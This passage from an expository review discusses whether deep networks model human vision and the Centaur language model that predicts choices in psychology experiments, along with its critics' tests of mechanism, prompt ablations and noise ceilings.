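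Bowers and colleagues also doubt that the visual system evolved to label objects. People use vision to judge distances, handle tools and work out how things are arranged. Evolution also modifies what is already there. The human spine, for example, is an awkward adaptation of one that suited four-legged animals. Training a network from scratch on one task may therefore produce a system quite different from the human visual system.

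Cao and Yamins allow for such mismatches, because they expect a network to differ from the brain wherever its task or resources differ. That is reasonable, but it could be used to excuse any failure. If a match counts as evidence for the theory, its defenders should say in advance which change to the training would remove a given mismatch. The texture experiments are a good example to follow, because Geirhos and colleagues changed one feature of the training images and the network's choices moved most of the way towards people's.

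### The replies to Bowers

In a 2023 commentary replying to Bowers, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues complained that he offered no rival model that could both recognise objects in photographs and predict the brain's responses. They thought that building a separate model for each psychological finding would fragment the science, and proposed instead adding more comparisons with human behaviour to Brain-Score. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise argue that networks offer psychology a general framework that researchers can extend to cover individual findings.

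Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, concede much more. They agree that networks often reach human accuracy by strategies unlike ours, and think the problem is getting worse as networks grow. They propose changing how networks learn, for example by rewarding them for using the parts of an image that people find informative.

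The complaint about rivals is fair if the aim is to predict responses to any photograph. Bowers and colleagues prefer models such as Hummel and Irving Biederman's, which describes objects by their parts and the relations between them but cannot take a photograph as input. That is a serious limitation for a model of vision, but the networks' failures are just as informative, because an experiment can show that a model is wrong before anyone has a better one.

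### Experiments that could settle the matter

Recording from neurons during controlled experiments would resolve much of the disagreement. Researchers could fit a network to IT neurons using ordinary photographs, then test it on images of cats with elephant skin. If its units respond to texture that merely correlates with shape in the photographs, its predictions should become much worse. Researchers could use Hummel and Stankiewicz's figures to run the same test for relations between parts.

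Researchers can also compare networks using images that the networks classify differently. In 2020 Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte designed images of handwritten digits that one network would classify with high confidence as one digit and another network as a different digit, and asked people what they saw. People's answers matched some networks better than others, even though those networks had seemed equally good on ordinary images.

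To test Cao and Yamins's explanation, researchers would have to change the task or the training, which are supposed to explain the visual system. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual areas that respond to faces. If the explanation is right, removing faces from a network's training should change its units in a corresponding way. The modeller would need to make that prediction before looking at the monkeys' neurons.

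The most direct test of the mechanism would be to silence part of V4 in a monkey and the matching part of the network, using a map between the two that was fitted while both were intact. The network would then have to predict how the IT neurons change and which objects the monkey starts to confuse. If the network labelled photographs by a different mechanism, there would be no particular reason to expect it to make the same mistakes.

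## Centaur: a language model that predicts choices in psychology experiments

Centaur is a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Its developers retrained it on records of people's behaviour in psychology experiments to predict the next choice a participant would make. Object-recognition networks, by contrast, learn from labelled photographs, and researchers compare them with people afterwards. Centaur's training resembles the approach of Dr Ingenia, the engineer in van Rooij and colleagues' thought experiment, who wanted to learn human behaviour from examples, but Centaur covers only experiments that can be written out in words.

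### Ten million choices as text

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 experiments into a collection called Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and each transcript covers one person's whole session. A transcript from a gambling experiment first describes the task, which is to win points from two slot machines, B and C. It then records that the person pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and won nothing, pressed B again and won 1 point, and so on. Other experiments involve remembering letters, choosing between lotteries or learning which cards predict rain.

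The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left these weights unchanged and added small adapters. Where Llama uses a table of weights W, Centaur uses

W + BA

where B and A are two narrow tables that training can adjust. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. B then has 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 8,000 columns, so together they contain only 128,000. The adapters added 0.15 per cent to Llama's size, and training them took about five days on a single chip. The training program counted errors only on the participants' choices, so Centaur did not spend its limited capacity on learning to predict the instructions.

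Before each choice, Centaur gives every option a probability. Its score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option that the person actually took. A probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total, a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61, and a coin toss between two options always adds 0.69, so lower scores are better. The next table converts the published averages back into typical probabilities:

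| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Altered task | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain | 19% | 15% | none available |

For the first test, the team trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and had it predict the choices of the rest. They compared its predictions with those of models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment, such as a model of how people weigh risks. Centaur's predictions were better in all but one of the experiments used for the comparison.

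In the second test, people chose between two magic carpets. The training data had only a version with spaceships, but the structure of the task was the same. The altered task had three options, a fairly small change since the training data included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on the American law school admission test. Centaur was only slightly better than Llama there, but the team had deliberately excluded logical reasoning from its training. Centaur also predicted behaviour in six further kinds of experiment that were not in the training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

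Centaur's uncertainty also helped to predict how long people took to respond. People usually respond more slowly when several options seem about equally good. In an analysis of nearly four million response times, Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, Llama's for 75 per cent and the specialised models' for 77 per cent.

Centaur impressed some experts. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the Stanford psychologist Russ Poldrack called it the first model able to do all these kinds of tasks just as a human participant would.

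### A model and a theory

In 1990 Allen Newell called for unified theories of cognition, each of which would explain many mental abilities with one set of mechanisms. Psychologists had many models for separate experiments, and he thought they needed a unified theory to make sense of their growing body of results.

Binz and colleagues claim to have taken a first step towards a unified theory of human cognition by building a model that predicts behaviour in many settings, but they leave it to future research to "translate this domain-general computational model" into that theory. They call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition and report that it won the equivalent of 16 "cognitive decathlons", contests in which rival models compete across ten experiments. According to Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, an earlier version of the paper went further, presenting Centaur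 as the first true unified model of human cognition.

The published claim is therefore that Centaur predicts choices across a wide range of experiments and that its predictions can help psychologists find explanations. Binz and colleagues support the second part with an example.

### From Centaur's predictions to a readable rule

In an experiment by Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen, people repeatedly judged which of two fictitious products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product. When the best expert approved only one of the two, that product really was the better one 90 per cent of the time. The figures for the others were 80, 70 and 60 per cent. Hilbig and Moshagen considered three strategies:

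- count the approvals and choose the product with more;
- follow the best expert who approved only one of the products; or
- add up the approvals, giving more weight to better experts.

Binz and colleagues gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, another language model, and asked it to explain the choices. One explanation it generated was that people count approvals first and consult the best expert only to break a tie. The team turned this into a program, which fitted the choices better than any of the three original strategies.

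They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which equals 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that the model gives to the observed choices. A lower AIC is better, and the 2k term penalizes extra parameters. DeepSeek's rule had an AIC of 181.7 and Centaur had one of 72.5, so people's choices were much more predictable than the rule implied.

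The team then used scientific regret minimisation, a method that Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths introduced in 2020. Many of the choices that a rule gets wrong may be slips or whims that no theory could predict. A second model that predicts well, even if nobody understands how, can help to separate these from the choices that a better rule could predict. Suppose someone makes a choice to which the rule gave a probability of 10 per cent. If Centaur gave it 12 per cent, the person may just have pressed the wrong key. If Centaur gave it 90 per cent, the rule has probably missed something systematic. Researchers normally need a large data set from the same kind of experiment to train the second model. Hilbig and Moshagen had fewer than 100 participants, so the team could not have used the method without a model already trained on data from many other experiments.

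In every choice that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, the person had sided with a better expert against the majority. In one of them, only the best expert approved of product A, and only the second and third experts approved of product B. The rule predicted B because it had more approvals, but the person chose A.

The team therefore used a weighted average of the two steps instead of applying them in a strict order. For example, suppose a person gives the best expert's opinion a weight of 0.6 and each vote in the majority's lead a weight of 0.4. She leans towards the expert if the majority leads by one vote (0.6 to 0.4), but towards the majority if it leads by two (0.8 to 0.6). The revised rule had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and is easy to understand. Comparing only the original three strategies had suggested that people weigh all the evidence, but the new comparison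 suggested that they combine two simple shortcuts.

In this example, Centaur's predictions showed that a better rule existed and where to look for it, but the explanation comes from the revised rule. We can use that rule to work out what people would do if a fifth expert joined, and why.

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the search. The language model Qwen3 received the current rule as a short program, along with the choices that Centaur predicted better, and rewrote the rule. After five rounds, the rules had an average AIC of 80.72, and the best reached 71.73. Several of the rules gave extra weight to the best expert, much like the rule the researchers had written themselves.

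The revised rules are judged on the same choices that suggested them, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new choices. An experimenter could test the rule in the example by showing new people products on which the majority's lead varies. Centaur may also be unnecessary for finding such rules, because an earlier method, in which a language model proposes rules and tests how well they fit, had already done equally well on this task without it.

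### Superhuman memory and missing mechanisms

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) praise Psych-101 as a resource but object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, ones that a wrong model would probably fail. Good average accuracy over millions of choices does not show whether a model reproduces the effects that psychologists use to choose between theories.

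They also report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) describes critics' complaints that Centaur recalls far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. Most people can repeat back only about seven digits, a limit psychologists study because it reveals something about how memory works. A language model can look back at every digit in its prompt, so nothing in its design produces the limit. It could still learn from transcripts that people tend to fail on longer lists, but a list longer than any in its training would expose the difference between the model and a person.

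Orr and colleagues work on cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which are programs with fixed components for memory, learning and action that modellers reuse across tasks. Such an architecture rules out some behaviour. No serious theory of this kind allows memories to become easier to retrieve simply because time has passed, or allows people to remember a long list better than a short one. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could be trained to reproduce either pattern, or almost any other data with some statistical regularity. They conclude that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition".

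They support this by pointing out that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. That ratio is misleading, because training adjusted only the adapters, which have about ten weights per choice. After training, Centaur also made definite predictions that could turn out wrong. But Orr and colleagues are right that the limits on its predictions come from its training data. If people had better memories for long lists, the same method would have produced a model that predicted better memory. Centaur's success therefore can't explain why people's memories work as they do.

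Response times illustrate the difference. Sternberg could reject a program for memory search because people's response times grew with the length of the list. Centaur takes no longer to make a hard choice than an easy one. Its uncertainty correlates with people's response times, but it has no steps whose durations could correspond to those of people's mental steps.

Orr and colleagues also question whether people and Centaur did the same experiments. In a "go/no-go" task, people see signals on a screen and must quickly press a key for one kind but not press it for another. Centaur gets a written description instead. A fair comparison would require giving people the same text, which Binz and colleagues had not done.

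Centaur also predicts brain activity, but a network can do this without sharing the brain's mechanism. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the magic-carpet task, or an abstract version of it, better than Llama's did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that models without Centaur's special training can also match the scans well. Language models that had only received a description of the magic-carpet task's structure came close to Centaur in predicting people's choices. The paper calls the inference from human-level behaviour to human-like processing the "ascription fallacy".

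### Running an experiment without human choices to follow

Centaur has usually seen a person's first 49 choices when it predicts the fiftieth. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes prediction too easy, and that a model of a participant should also be able to do the experiment by itself.

They illustrate this with a task in which one slot machine pays out more often than another for 50 trials, and then the two swap. Suppose a person always picks the first machine until the swap and the second one afterwards. A very simple model might predict, with 90 per cent confidence, that she will repeat her last choice. In 100 trials it is wrong only once after the first choice, and its average score is an excellent 0.13. When the same model makes its own choices, it switches at random about once every ten trials, whether or not it is winning.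 It has learned nothing about rewards, which the experiment is designed to study.

Namazova and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices in three tasks, feeding each choice and its result back into the prompt:

- After the two slot machines swapped, Centaur changed its preference only weakly, and in some runs it carried on with the old machine to the end. Llama's behaviour was closer to the expected pattern, although Centaur had been better at predicting choices.
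- In the horizon task, people get either one free choice or six after some practice. They explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn. Centaur showed no such effect.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking with old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

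Centaur had trained on tasks like the first two, but not on card sorting. In the first task, the comparison was with a simulated learner instead of real people, though many experiments show that people do adapt after a swap like the one in that task.

Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations, with better results. In their version of the horizon task, Centaur won about as many points as people (an average of 54.1, compared with 52.8) and showed a similar tendency to try the less familiar machine. In the spaceship task, its runs varied in much the same way as people's. Some took into account which planet a spaceship usually reaches, others repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others mixed the two strategies.

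The two groups measured different things in the horizon task, which may explain part of the conflict. A simulated participant can match people's average reward without improving from trial to trial as they do. But it is hard to see how Centaur could explore as people do without exploring more when it has more choices left. Until someone resolves the conflict, researchers can't safely use Centaur to try out experiments in place of people, which Binz and colleagues suggest as one of its uses.

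### Removing the task from the prompt

Researchers have also tested which parts of the transcript Centaur needs. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, examined four experiments. In some, they kept only the person's earlier choices, and Centaur still predicted the next choice better than the specialised models, which had information about the task. In others, they removed the earlier choices but kept the task, and Centaur did worse than the specialised models. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

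Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, chose the four tasks on which Centaur had been most successful and altered the prompts in three ways:

| Prompt | Tasks on which Centaur beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Only the person's choices | 2 of 4 |

The misleading instructions told Centaur always to answer J. Centaur still predicted what the participants had done. Liu and Ding infer that it does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial cues. They report that Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts on every task, so the instructions had some effect.

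The test with misleading instructions is less damaging to Centaur than it looks. A person given those instructions would presumably press J every time, but the rest of the transcript showed someone pressing other keys, so a forecaster would be right to disregard the instructions when predicting that person's next choice. The result confirms that Centaur predicts what a participant will do and does not take part in the experiment as a person would. The tests that showed Centaur only the choices are stronger evidence that it uses a shortcut, but they covered very few tasks.

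*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) found evidence in Centaur's favor. The researchers tested Centaur on nine studies of how programmers read code, a much more complicated activity than anything in its training. Centaur matched the programmers' answers better than Llama did. When the researchers removed parts of the prompts, they found that Centaur depended less than Llama on earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task.

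### Small models and masked prompts

Oh and Gobet (2026) repeated the tests on a larger scale in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on Psych-101 and compared them with their own reproduction of Centaur.

On new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. With adapters as narrow as Centaur's, a model with 3 billion weights matched the one with 70 billion. With adapters four times as wide, 0.6 billion weights were enough. Eight models that Oh and Gobet compared closely, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, gave people's actual choices typical probabilities of between 58 and 60 per cent. (This average counts every task equally, so it is not comparable with the earlier table.)

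The same eight models differed much more on eighteen experiments they had not trained on, where the typical probabilities ranged from 36 to 45 per cent. Larger models did better, as they had before the extra training. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one. Training on Psych-101 therefore improved small models' predictions a great deal for its own experiments but much less for others.

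To find out what the models had learned to use, Oh and Gobet removed information from the prompts in stages. First they took away the instructions. Next they masked the content of what people saw and what happened after each choice, so that a prompt might mention "some points" instead of 8 points, and cut the instructions to a bare list of possible answers. Finally they removed everything except that list and the earlier choices. They measured the fraction of learned information that remained with

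R = (ln k − score with altered prompt) / (ln k − score with original prompt)

where k is the number of options, so ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 with the original prompt and 0.48 with an altered one, R is 0.21/0.25, or about 0.84.

Across 27 experiments, R averaged 0.84 after the first stage, −0.12 after the second and −0.26 after the third. The instructions accounted for 12.5 per cent of the total drop in R, and the content of the stimuli and feedback for 75.7 per cent. Liu and Ding were right that the instructions matter little, but Xie and Zhu's result with earlier choices alone came from two tasks and does not hold for most others.

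Another test was whether shuffling the order of trials changed the models' predictions. In one experiment, people see three objects at a time and pick the odd one out, so the order of earlier sets should not matter. Shuffling them hardly changed the predictions. In another, people choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in this experiment, as it should.

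This is good evidence against the claim that such models only continue a sequence of choices. It shows less clearly that the masked information was worth exactly 75.7 per cent. A model that merely lacked information could guess and get an R of zero. These models did worse than that, so the strange prompts must also have misled them. Oh and Gobet also tested their own eight models, not Centaur, which may rely on different cues even though it was trained on the same data.

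### What a noise ceiling is good for

Oh and Gobet do not consider their models theories of cognition. In their view, the models propose no mechanism and "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using the models to estimate noise ceilings.

People's choices are partly random, so they have a noise ceiling, just as recordings from neurons do. Suppose that a person faced with the same two lotteries picks the first 70 per cent of the time, apparently at random. The best possible model gives the first lottery a probability of 0.7, and its average score is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. A theory that scores 0.62 has captured almost everything that is predictable, while one that scores 0.68 has captured only a small part of it.

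In this example, one could find the ceiling by offering the same choice many times. That does not work when people learn, because their experience is different each time they choose. A flexible model trained on data from many people can estimate the ceiling instead. Oh and Gobet cite as an example a 2023 study by Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues, who trained networks on 82.8 million moves in the game four-in-a-row. The networks revealed situations in which people's moves were predictable but the leading theory of how people plan in this game predicted them incorrectly.

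Scientific regret minimisation applies the same idea to single choices, so it can show a psychologist where a theory fails as well as by how much. The estimate is useful even though nobody understands the model that produced it.

It can be wrong, however, because a flexible model's score only sets a minimum for how predictable behaviour is, and a better model might score higher. Oh and Gobet found that models of very different sizes performed almost equally well on familiar tasks, and that adding more participants helped less and less. This suggests a real ceiling. But all the models had similar designs and learned in the same way, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit may come from the method. Larger models kept doing better on experiments unlike those in Psych-101, so there is no sign of a ceiling there.

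A ceiling can also be too high for a particular theory. If people tend to press the same key twice, a flexible model will learn this and its score will improve, but a theory of how people weigh experts' opinions does not have to explain that habit. Before concluding that the theory is flawed, researchers have to look at what the unexplained choices have in common, as Binz and colleagues did.

### More data and more human models

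Much of Centaur's value may depend on whether its training carries over to new tasks, which its developers have since tested with more data. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training, Centaur predicted these responses better than Llama, with an average effect size of 0.28. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The result counters the suspicion that Centaur had only memorised quirks of the experiments it was trained on, but it does not address the objections about mechanisms.

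The same study found that ordinary language models become worse at predicting people's choices when companies train them to be helpful assistants. The decline was small on average but appeared in nearly every comparison, and it was larger in newer generations of one model family. This is probably because companies reward the models for correct answers, while people make mistakes. Centaur's developers trained it to predict those mistakes too.

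They also added each participant's age, nationality, education, diagnosis and questionnaire results to language models' prompts. This had almost no effect on how well the models predicted that person's choices, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02. The researchers did not report this test for Centaur, but the result suggests that we cannot expect a prompt describing a brain injury or a sleepless night to show how it would change someone's choices. If a model of memory has a separate part for storage, researchers can change that part and compare the model's predictions with a patient who has the corresponding injury, but nobody knows which of Centaur's weights to change for such a test.

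Binz and colleagues hope to look for such parts. They propose using methods that find meaningful patterns in a network's activity to form hypotheses about how people process information. Psychologists could then test these hypotheses in experiments. If this worked, it would begin to supply the mechanism that Orr and colleagues say is missing.

### Putting prediction first

The dispute over Centaur is part of an older one about what psychologists should aim for. In 2017 Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that psychologists had focused so much on explanation that many of their theories predicted little. Researchers often fitted a model to one small sample and never tested it on another. Yarkoni and Westfall recommended that psychologists adopt practices from machine learning, including large samples and tests on data not used for fitting, and put prediction first for a while. They expected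 this to lead to better explanations in the long run.

In 2021, Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues proposed a way of combining explanation and prediction. Some researchers estimate the effect of a particular cause but do not ask how much of people's behaviour it accounts for. Others predict behaviour accurately as long as circumstances stay the same. Hofman and colleagues called for more work that predicts outcomes when circumstances change, including when someone intervenes. Binz and colleagues cite the 2021 paper in support of building predictive models.

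By that standard, Centaur's tests on new stories and altered tasks count for more than its results on new participants. These are still mild changes, and its trouble with card sorting suggests it may struggle with larger ones. Yarkoni and Westfall's complaint nevertheless applies to many of the specialised models that Centaur beat. On the task with three options, the specialised model gave people's choices a typical probability of 38 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Namazova and colleagues point out that psychologists normally adjust such models to each person, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. Even so, adding a third option should not make a theory of how people explore fail almost completely.

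Others think psychology needs the opposite correction. Norris and Cutler (2021), in *More why, less how*, warn that scientists periodically put describing the world ahead of explaining it. Van Rooij and Guest reject the use of AI models as shortcuts in the study of cognition, according to Radboud University's report on their 2026 article about combining psychology with AI. Van Rooij compares using the models this way to relying on a cheat code.

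Frank and Goodman (2026), in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, take a position between these. They are optimistic about AI models because they can process much the same sentences and images as people, whereas older models usually needed a researcher to translate an experiment into a few numbers. But they want modellers to train AI models on about as much input as a person receives and test them with carefully designed experiments. Centaur meets neither condition fully. Llama had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime when Binz and colleagues retrained it, and most of Centaur's tests measured average accuracy. If a model were trained on about as much language as a child receives, researchers could remove one kind of experience from its training and compare it with children who had missed that experience, much as they could compare vision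 networks with monkeys raised without seeing faces.
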